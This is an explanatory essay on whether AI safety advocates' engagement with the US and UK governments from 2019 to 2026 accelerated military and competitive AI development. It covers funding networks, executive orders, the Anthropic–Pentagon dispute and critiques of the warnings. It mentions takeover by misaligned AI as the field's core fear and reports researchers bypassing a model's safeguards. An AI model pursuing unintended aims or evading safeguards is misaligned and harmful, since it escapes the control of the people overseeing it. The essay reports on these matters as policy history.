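# Did the AI safety community's courting of governments backfire? The debate since 2024

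## How did the AI safety community seek influence over governments?

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders, think tanks and campaigners whose main concern is that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. It has no common leadership or agreed policy. For years its members mostly did technical research and argued among themselves. From 2019, and especially in 2023, some of them tried to persuade governments, mainly those of the United States and the United Kingdom, to take the danger seriously. Since 2024, members and outside critics have disputed whether the attempt backfired by making military or competitive AI programmes stronger, earlier or less careful than they would otherwise have been.

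Many of the people and much of the money in AI safety policy work came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The largest funder of this work is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 and draws mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has also had close ties to AI companies. Politico's investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, that Moskovitz invested in its rival Anthropic in 2021, and that Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board.

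The AI safety community most fears misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. The danger grows with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans across nearly all mental work, and with superintelligence, which would far exceed them. In the interviews behind *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), people in the field most often described disaster as a takeover by an unaligned system, though some described slower routes, such as extreme inequality or the collapse of human institutions. They placed most of their hope in technical work but also hoped for sensible regulation.

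Technical work does not solve the problem of incentives. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gains by finishing first, so each has a reason to skimp on safety, and a careful team that slows down alone falls behind. A government could make all the teams within its country slow down together, but doing the same across countries would require a treaty or something like one.

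### Early reluctance

People have worried that talk of an AI race might start one for about as long as they have talked about it. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), Brian Tomasik described how a friend had warned him against publicising the idea, because governments might take it seriously and begin sooner. He also quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed self-improving AI with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. They thought the military would not try to prevent such AI, since holding back would only raise the chance that a foreign power got there first.

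Tomasik nonetheless judged publicity "not too risky". He argued that films had already spread the idea of super-powerful AI, that officials could not verify limits on a technology they did not understand, and that governments that considered the matter decades in advance would have time to negotiate before they panicked. The last argument was probably the strongest in 2013, but it was much weaker by 2023, when companies were already selling capable models and nobody could count on having decades to negotiate.

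A related doubt led Open Philanthropy to prefer research, training and general advice to most campaigns for particular rules. Around the turn of 2021, Muehlhauser asked in its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by giving the lead to states with lower safety standards. He did not know, and he used the term "sign uncertainty" for doubt about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm. He illustrated the problem with a $1 million grant that has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units. Adding a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm halves that to 40 − 20 = 20, even though the grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm.

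The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller EA fund, set a much higher bar for projects that dealt with policymakers than for policy research. In 2022, its managers feared that such projects might promote harmful policies, make the subject partisan, or make people who cared about the long-term future look incompetent or unrealistic to officials. Some applicants replied that staying silent also had drawbacks, because officials would listen to somebody else.

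Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote early in 2023 that most of the ways governments might get involved in AI made him nervous. He thought governments find it harder than companies to drop rules that no longer make sense, and are far too receptive to a "competition" frame, which focuses on building powerful AI before other countries do. He wanted more weight on a "caution" frame, in which a furious race could leave everyone worse off. His suggestions were modest: avoid premature moves, hire thoughtful people, pay for alignment research (work on making AI pursue the aims its makers intend), and gather intelligence on other countries' progress, partly to avoid racing out of paranoia. Even these suggestions gave the national security establishment a role, since Karnofsky named DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as a possible funder of the alignment research.

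Not all the reluctance was principled. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many members expected officials to laugh at them. Some had little wish to slow AI down at all. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, called the lack of interest in her circles notable and misjudged. Members were already using the argument from foreign competition on each other, well before most of them had met a senator. One of the objections Grace addressed, from the blogger Scott Alexander, was that if the safety community slowed anyone, it would mostly slow the United States, and others would win the arms race.

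### Expert advice from inside

Participants in the later debate often blur three kinds of engagement. Analysts, fellows and officials gave expert advice from inside government or close to it. Scientists and campaigners issued public warnings. Some people lobbied for particular laws. The distinction matters because each can go wrong in a different way. An adviser has to work on what the host institution wants, someone who issues a public warning cannot choose who acts on it or how, and a lobbyist makes enemies of those the law would burden.

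The community first sought influence by advising governments from the inside, and this work received most of the money. Open Philanthropy had a nuclear precedent in mind. When the Soviet Union was breaking up in 1991, two American foundations paid for a study of what might happen to its nuclear weapons. Ash Carter, who co-wrote the study, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then stayed to help their staff draft a bill. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser cited the case to show that such work can have large effects, and said explicitly that he was not suggesting AI needed urgent arms control.

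In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and two further grants in 2021 brought the total to about $102 million. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argues that national-security officials focus too much on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents or arms-race dynamics, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make those risks much worse. This reasoning contrasts with later accusations that the community stoked a race. CSET was meant to give these officials better advice, and it hired people they already trusted so that they would listen. Jason Matheny, its first director, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. William Hannas had been the CIA's main analyst of Chinese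 science in its open-source branch, and Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing.

The funder did record reservations that heavy government involvement might be premature, and that CSET could bring on regulation too early by drawing attention to AI and security. It did not list the possibility that a security think tank with strong expertise on China would intensify the competition the funder hoped to reduce.

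The community also sought influence by funding staff. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays the salaries of technology specialists in government. According to Politico's investigation, by October 2023 the money supported more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the Senate majority leader's three lieutenants on AI, each had a Horizon fellow, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

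It is unclear how far these fellows promoted the community's views. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, denied that the programme pursued policy goals or screened applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity. Once in post, the fellows worked on their hosts' priorities. A spokesperson for the House Science Committee said its fellow advanced priorities that included "innovation and American competitiveness", and the fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip-making. Some in the community complained that too few people in Washington had the job of thinking about AI and extinction, and that most were building influence to use later.

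RAND, the think tank that has advised the US military since the 1940s, became the third channel after Matheny took charge of it in 2022. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* lists a $5.5 million gift in April 2023 to be spent at Matheny's discretion, which he put into policy training and a research fund. RAND received another $10.5 million six months later, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* shows that part of it went to a new research centre for China studies.

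### Public warnings

The public warnings of 2023 cost far less and reached far more people. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter in which it asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If they refused, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, thought this far too weak. In Time, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and said states should be ready to use force to uphold it.

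On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit to which Open Philanthropy had given $5.2 million, issued the Statement on AI Risk. The statement is a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it (Roose 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Professors from Chinese universities also signed.

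The statement's brevity helped to gather signatures but left the remedy open. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, asked for guardrails, new institutions and "global action" on the scale of past cooperation over nuclear risks, but he named no law or agency. An official who accepted the statement could conclude that the country needed a treaty, or that it needed to build the dangerous technology first. The comparison with nuclear weapons supports both conclusions, because the great powers raced to build them and later agreed to limit them.

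### Lobbying for licences

The law that members pressed for most in 2023 would have required companies to get a government license to work on the most advanced AI. In April Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a network of policy groups a detailed proposal to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet; RAND later explained that it was unfinished. Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose work Open Philanthropy had also funded, advocated it too. Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley included licensing in a legislative framework.

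In Alstott's case, advice was hard to distinguish from lobbying. He was a think-tank expert whose plan resembled a bill, and in September he testified about AI's existential risks to a Senate subcommittee. The safety-minded companies also disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June because it "looks like picking winners".

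### The Biden order and the Bletchley summit

Congress passed no licensing law, but on 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that went partway towards licensing. Section 4 required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. This was the order's central requirement, and it relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Section 4 also directed NIST, the federal standards agency, to write guidelines for safe AI.

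RAND contributed to this. Matheny told colleagues that month that its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The export controls limit sales of advanced chips to China. In 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny demanding an account of RAND's role. Cruz's letter is openly hostile, but it collects the main evidence: Politico had reported that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts, above all for section 4, and the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony. RAND's spokesperson acknowledged only initial recommendations for some provisions. The reported drafts are better evidence of influence than the match with the testimony, which doesn't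 show who influenced whom, since Alstott and Matheny had both worked in the Biden White House and could have shared these ideas with former colleagues all along.

Britain moved faster. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce with an initial £100 million to study the most advanced models. It chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just published an essay warning against a race to "God-like AI", to lead the taskforce. Politico's investigation claimed, without supporting detail, that researchers affiliated with EA largely dominated British efforts to regulate advanced AI. On 1 and 2 November Sunak hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a declaration that acknowledged AI's potential for catastrophic harm and promised cooperation. The taskforce became the AI Safety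 Institute, which tests advanced models for the government.

Bletchley was the high point for those who wanted AI framed as a reason for caution, because rivals met there to discuss a shared danger. But officials quickly gave the subject their own meanings. Vice President Kamala Harris told reporters there that misinformation was among the greatest threats to democracy, which was not what the signatories of the May statement had mainly meant by risk.

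### Disputes over China and secrecy

The community never had one view of China. In 2013, Tomasik thought a race between governments might be preferable to a "Wild West" of a dozen private developers, since states could at least bargain with each other or impose moratoria. In 2023, Grace argued in Time against the claim that careful Western laboratories must race to stop a reckless Chinese one from winning. Her objection was that if the AI itself is the danger, whoever finishes first may lose along with everyone else, unlike in an ordinary arms race.

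The community was divided at least as sharply over candour. Policy staff often led with more immediate and respectable dangers, such as terrorists with bioweapons or misuse by foreign adversaries, and mentioned extinction briefly or not at all. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue from November 2023, one participant accepted that "we're systematically misleading people about how worried we are". Defenders of the practice thought it reasonable to start with concerns officials already had. But an official who hears mainly about foreign adversaries may well draw a different lesson from one who hears that any country's AI could escape control, and this reticence makes it hard to establish afterwards which message governments received. The dispute has continued. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) faults think tanks for prizing respectability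 when, by his account, most policymakers have still never heard of superintelligence or its extinction risk.

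## What have governments done with AI since 2024?

The debate over backfire is largely about what governments, especially the American one, did in 2025 and 2026. Their decisions mainly put public money into AI capabilities, expanded military use of AI, intensified rivalry with China, and gave security agencies more control over what AI companies release and to whom.

Advocacy could have backfired in one of these cases and not in another. Suppose warnings about dangerous models persuaded officials to inspect new models before release, but the Pentagon would have bought the same models anyway. Advocates would then share responsibility for the inspections but not for the purchases. Even the inspections would not clearly count as a backfire. They might catch dangers and delay reckless releases, or they might mainly give an intelligence agency first use of a new weapon, and they could easily do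 both.

### Dominance becomes official policy

President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This ended its reporting requirements for AI developers. Three days later, Trump signed an order that made "global AI dominance" an explicit aim of American policy. Talk of a national contest predated that order. A congressional commission had recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024.

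In February 2025 France hosted a successor to the Bletchley summit and called it an Action Summit instead of a Safety Summit. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, and British officials complained that the text neglected national security. Within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). In June the United States renamed its own safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The European Union signed the declaration and also used the summit to announce a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres.

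The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. Trump described "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a national security imperative. The plan has more than 90 recommendations, including lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres, sales of American AI systems to allies, tighter enforcement of chip controls and quicker military adoption. It also includes less prominent safety measures, under which CAISI was to test the most advanced models for national security risks and agencies were to fund research into how AI systems work and how to control them.

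The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift since the Biden administration from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. Even a government that protected its models perfectly from theft and hacking could miss misalignment, the danger that most worried the AI safety community, because misalignment arises inside the system.

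### Public money for capabilities

The clearest federal programme to build AI is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. He told the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, to combine their supercomputers with the government's scientific data, train scientific models, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate experiments. The order's stated purpose was faster discovery in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology, and it did not set AGI as a goal. But the department also maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed it to develop AI for national security missions through the same programme.

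It is hard to tell how much new money followed. A president can redirect effort by executive order, but only Congress can appropriate funds. The Genesis order and the AI orders of June 2026 relied on whatever money Congress made available. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for a cybersecurity clearinghouse that Trump had told it to set up.

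Private companies have paid for most of the largest projects. When Trump announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025, OpenAI and its partners, not the government, promised to invest up to $500 billion in data centres. The government may yet become an investor too. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes Trump's interest in having it take stakes in the leading AI companies, as it has in the chipmaker Intel. So far, though, the government's AI programme resembles the Manhattan Project more in rhetoric than in spending. The Manhattan Project was a secret weapons programme that the state paid for and controlled, while Genesis mostly puts existing laboratories and data to new use.

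### Military use

Military use is better documented, because a lawsuit put part of it on the public record. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, when Biden was president. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into the Pentagon's work. Anthropic, which has close ties to the AI safety community, was therefore already a military supplier before any dispute began.

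Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance but gave up most of its others. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. In a January 2026 memorandum, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" and ordered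 officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's contractors, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Biden had used the same law to make AI companies report their safety tests. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

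The courts have since disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The official justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three measures, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any comparable model. Lin also noted that Hegseth's two threats made little sense together, since one implied that the company was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. A month later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. In October Anthropic asked the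 full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November.

By then Trump had made the department's position general policy. In NSPM-11, which he signed on 5 June 2026, he promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. Agencies must make sure no company can disable, degrade or withhold an AI system the military depends on, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Hegseth had 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. He and the intelligence chiefs had 120 days to speed up the purchase of the most advanced models from several suppliers.

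Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes Trump's memorandum, which replaced one of Biden's, as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. That is fair but incomplete, because Trump also required military AI to be reliable and controllable and ordered research on both. In the memorandum, "controllability" means the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, which is close to what safety researchers want. The main change is that commanders now decide, within the law, what a system is fit to do, and its maker has no veto. That makes the military's use of AI less careful when the maker is the more cautious party, as Anthropic was in this dispute.

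### Rivalry and talks with China

Competition with China has sometimes determined what American policy contains. In May 2026 Trump withdrew a draft order on reviewing advanced AI models hours before he was due to sign it. According to Just Security, he withdrew it because it might have slowed American companies racing against Chinese ones. NSPM-11 also directed the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI that threatened American security or competitiveness.

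The Chinese government has promoted AI by other means, which the Cairo Review calls "state steering". Officials guide private companies through procurement, registration rules, access to computing power and national plans. They have reason to avoid outright takeovers, which could drive away the engineers they need. The "AI Plus" policy aims to spread AI through industry, services and government. For military AI, the official formula is "safe, reliable, controllable", with the state holding final authority. The position in NSPM-11 is much the same.

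American and Chinese officials also held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump revived the subject, and The Cairo Review reports that the two governments considered a dialogue on advanced models at the Beijing summit in May 2026, mainly because of Mythos, an Anthropic model with a rare ability to find and exploit software flaws. After another summit, in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

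Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump announced that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said both countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

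The talks suggest that a government can take AI seriously and do more than race. They are weaker evidence of restraint, because neither side has announced a limit on what it will build. Rivals can talk while continuing to build, as Washington and Moscow did when they set up a hotline in 1963 and kept adding to their nuclear arsenals for years.

### Security control over companies

Trump signed a revised version of the withdrawn order on 2 June 2026, after AI models had proved able to break into computer systems. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) has the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, help develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model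 for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

Trump's order states that it does not impose mandatory licensing, which members of the AI safety community had sought in 2023. It is also much narrower than their proposals, since its tests concern cyberattacks and not misalignment. It gives an intelligence agency the central decision.

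Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department went much further and used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two versions of a model Anthropic had just released. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected partners doing defensive security work. The ban applied to foreign nationals in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everybody's access to both. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

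The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same software flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one working attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It trained a new filter against the technique and promised officials wider access to future models before release. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to the market on 1 July.

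OpenAI avoided a similar order by giving way in advance. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want this to become "the long-term default". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's voluntary framework is voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Anthropic itself believes that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent process that Congress has written into law, which the government did not have when it used that power in June 2026.

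Trump gave the intelligence agencies another role in October, when he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump said the force would also reach out to public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its stated purpose was American leadership in AI, but *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers it would have. The intelligence director might use it to militarise AI, or the FTC chairman might use it to police companies, so its creation alone is weak evidence of either.

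Control of this kind may slow AI as well as militarise it. In *Locked Down*, Leicht explains how the slowdown could happen without a formal ban. Once the NSA sees new models first, officials can delay a release by taking longer over their tests or asking for another briefing. Companies go along because they fear harsher measures. Leicht regards securitisation, the treatment of AI as a matter of national security, as inevitable and partly justified. But he worries that secrecy would shut out the independent researchers who now help investigate failures, and he suspects that security agencies would sacrifice safety to deploy systems.

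The June directive delayed the release of AI but not necessarily its development. It stopped sales, and it may have hindered some research by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, but it set no limit on training. According to The Cairo Review, reports emerged in early June that the NSA was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered the agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Such policies could delay the public's access to advanced AI while speeding up the military's.

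In December 2026 the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret, according to a New York Times report that Digg summarised in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). It reportedly also asked them to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, announced no pause, but said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. The reported request partly resembles the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023, but it covered a single field and would have let some work continue in coordination with an intelligence agency.

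## Why might warning a government about AI make it build AI faster?

Anyone who warns a government about advanced AI claims that it will be immensely powerful and that the people who build it may lose control of it. A government that believes both claims has a reason to hold back, but if it believes only the first, it has a reason to build AI faster. So a campaign to slow AI down could speed it up, even if the campaigners are sincere and everything they say is true.

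Ben Landau-Taylor (2025) argued in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that the community was making this mistake. The essay appeared in Palladium magazine on 31 January 2025, eight days after Trump made AI dominance official policy. Landau-Taylor studies industrial economics, and from about 2012 to 2016 he helped organise the rationalists, a movement that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking and overlaps heavily with EA. He calls the people he criticises "AI Doomers", though he admits that many of them find the name offensive.

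### Landau-Taylor's argument

His argument has four premises:

1. The AI safety community is persuading officials that superintelligent AI is achievable, supremely powerful and too dangerous to leave to private companies.
2. Every time in the past century that the US government has become convinced of a new technology's importance, it has driven research and development for military purposes.
3. The researchers who now work for AI companies would do the same work for the government, probably in military laboratories.
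4. Delay would not make up for this, because American institutions are getting less competent and a later government would probably handle AI worse.

It follows that a successful campaign for regulation would end in a state AI programme and not in a slowdown.

Landau-Taylor is unclear about how much harm this would do. He writes in one place that regulation would merely shift the research from companies to the government, and in another that the community is on track to accelerate it. Moving the same people to a new employer wouldn't speed up the research unless the government also added money, chips, electricity or recruits, or removed obstacles that hold companies back. The government could do all of those things, but it could also slow the research by splitting scarce researchers and hardware between rival projects.

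The premise about history is mostly right but too strong. Landau-Taylor does not go through the cases. Nuclear weapons, rockets and early computers all fit, but genetic engineering does not. When biologists warned in the 1970s that recombinant DNA might be dangerous, the US government responded with safety guidelines for the research it funded, and most of the money went to medicine. Nuclear power is a mixed case, because the Atomic Energy Commission both built warheads and licensed civilian reactors for two decades. The US government did roughly the same with AI in June 2026, regulating and militarising it at once.

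The prediction about researchers has not come true so far. The Pentagon buys models from companies, which still own them and employ the people who make them. The government has taken more control over who may use the most capable models and pressed for faster military use. These actions are closer to Landau-Taylor's forecast than to what the campaigners of 2023 wanted, but well short of a state programme run from military laboratories.

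### The parallel with DeepMind and OpenAI

Landau-Taylor's main evidence is that the community had made the same mistake before, with entrepreneurs. He traces DeepMind's early funding to people in the rationalists' circle. Its first investor, Peter Thiel, donated to Yudkowsky's research institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, the rationalists' most important donor, also invested early.

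OpenAI began in a similar way. According to Landau-Taylor, its founders were inspired by Yudkowsky's arguments about how powerful AI could become, and more immediately by a Future of Life Institute conference. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety there and co-founded OpenAI months later. In 2017, a grant from Open Philanthropy gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. From 2015 to 2022, EA leaders also openly helped the laboratories recruit, including by inviting their heads to speak at EA conferences. Landau-Taylor writes that leading figures in the community have since regretted helping to launch the companies.

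He also says that in 2013 he asked two prominent rationalists, including the head of MIRI at the time, why they expected their awareness campaign to help when it might inspire people to build AI faster. By his account, both knew the arms-race argument and agreed that their campaign could well make things worse, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh that risk. This is his recollection of private conversations, but it is plausible, since Tomasik was discussing the same worry in print that year.

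Landau-Taylor concedes a point that weakens his forecast. In 2013, he and others imagined safety researchers rushing towards AGI to compete with credible foreign projects, as in the Space Race. Instead, American companies competed for profit. People who worried about an arms race were right that publicity could feed one but wrong about who would compete, so their record gives only limited support to the claim that the military comes next.

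The parallel is weaker for governments in two other ways. In 2010 very few people with money thought that anyone could build human-level AI, so a persuasive argument could change what an investor did. By 2023 officials could try ChatGPT for themselves, so they learned much less from another warning. Officials also usually need a budget, a legal basis and the agreement of several other people before they can act, while an entrepreneur can start a company after a conversation. Landau-Taylor has good evidence that ideas about AI's power helped to start two laboratories, but he can't assume that they had the same effect on the Pentagon.

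### How the danger gets lost

Other members of the community had explained how a warning can go wrong in a dispute over campaigns for a pause, without relying on the history of American technology policy. When Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom first wrote about the dangers of AI, many readers concluded that nobody should build it, but a few concluded that they should build it themselves and helped start the current race between companies. If campaigners take the same warning to politicians, some governments may hold back while others build, and governments can do much more harm than start-ups.

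A warning can lead to a dangerous system being built even if most people who hear it heed the danger, because it takes only one group drawn to the power to build it. Suppose ten groups could build such a system, and each has a 10% chance of responding to the warning by doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one builds it is about 65%.

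Few governments could afford to compete at the frontier, which lowers the chance that at least one builds AI. With two governments and the same odds for each, that chance falls to 19%. But governments do not decide independently. Once one starts, the other has a new reason to follow, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

Something similar can happen within a single government. An official who believes that AI is powerful can act on that belief by buying it, funding it or keeping it from a rival. Acting on the belief that nobody can control AI is harder, because stopping its development requires cooperation from Congress, several companies and probably China. Over time, an agency may therefore act only on the part of the warning about AI's power.

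If this is right, the content of the message matters a great deal. Policy staff who talked to officials mainly about foreign adversaries, and left extinction to the end of the meeting, were leaving out much of the danger, which officials were already inclined to overlook. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* went further and urged the United States to win. One LessWrong commenter proposed using officials' competitive instinct by telling Washington that it was in a race to solve alignment, with misaligned AI as one of the hostile powers. That might work, but officials could easily adopt the idea of a race and forget about alignment.

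The critic of the pause campaign put the odds that it did net good at about even, because a delay of even a few years might be worth a lot. That seems reasonable, since the mechanism gives a reason to expect some harm from a warning but no way to estimate how much. One reply was that it was too late to worry about this, since the companies already had enough money and talent to end the world without government help. The critic answered that attention to AI had not yet peaked, so more of it could still make matters worse.

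In a March 2026 post excerpted in *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026), Casey Mock applied the argument to Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic. He compared Hegseth to a six-year-old who has watched fast-food advertisements all day and is then driven past the restaurant. Mock argued that rationalists and effective altruists had insisted for years that whoever controlled AI would control the future. In his view, they had imagined officials who would weigh their interests sensibly, and had not considered what an impulsive official would do with that information.

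Mock is right that the community's arguments often assume calm and well-informed officials. But the dispute with Anthropic has a simpler explanation. The Pentagon already used Claude and wanted a supplier that could not refuse a lawful request. A defence secretary could want the same from a maker of trucks or radios without having heard that AI would decide the course of history. Mock also thinks that almost all of the community's predictions have been wrong. That judgement looked much weaker a few months later, when models that could break into computer systems had alarmed the White House.

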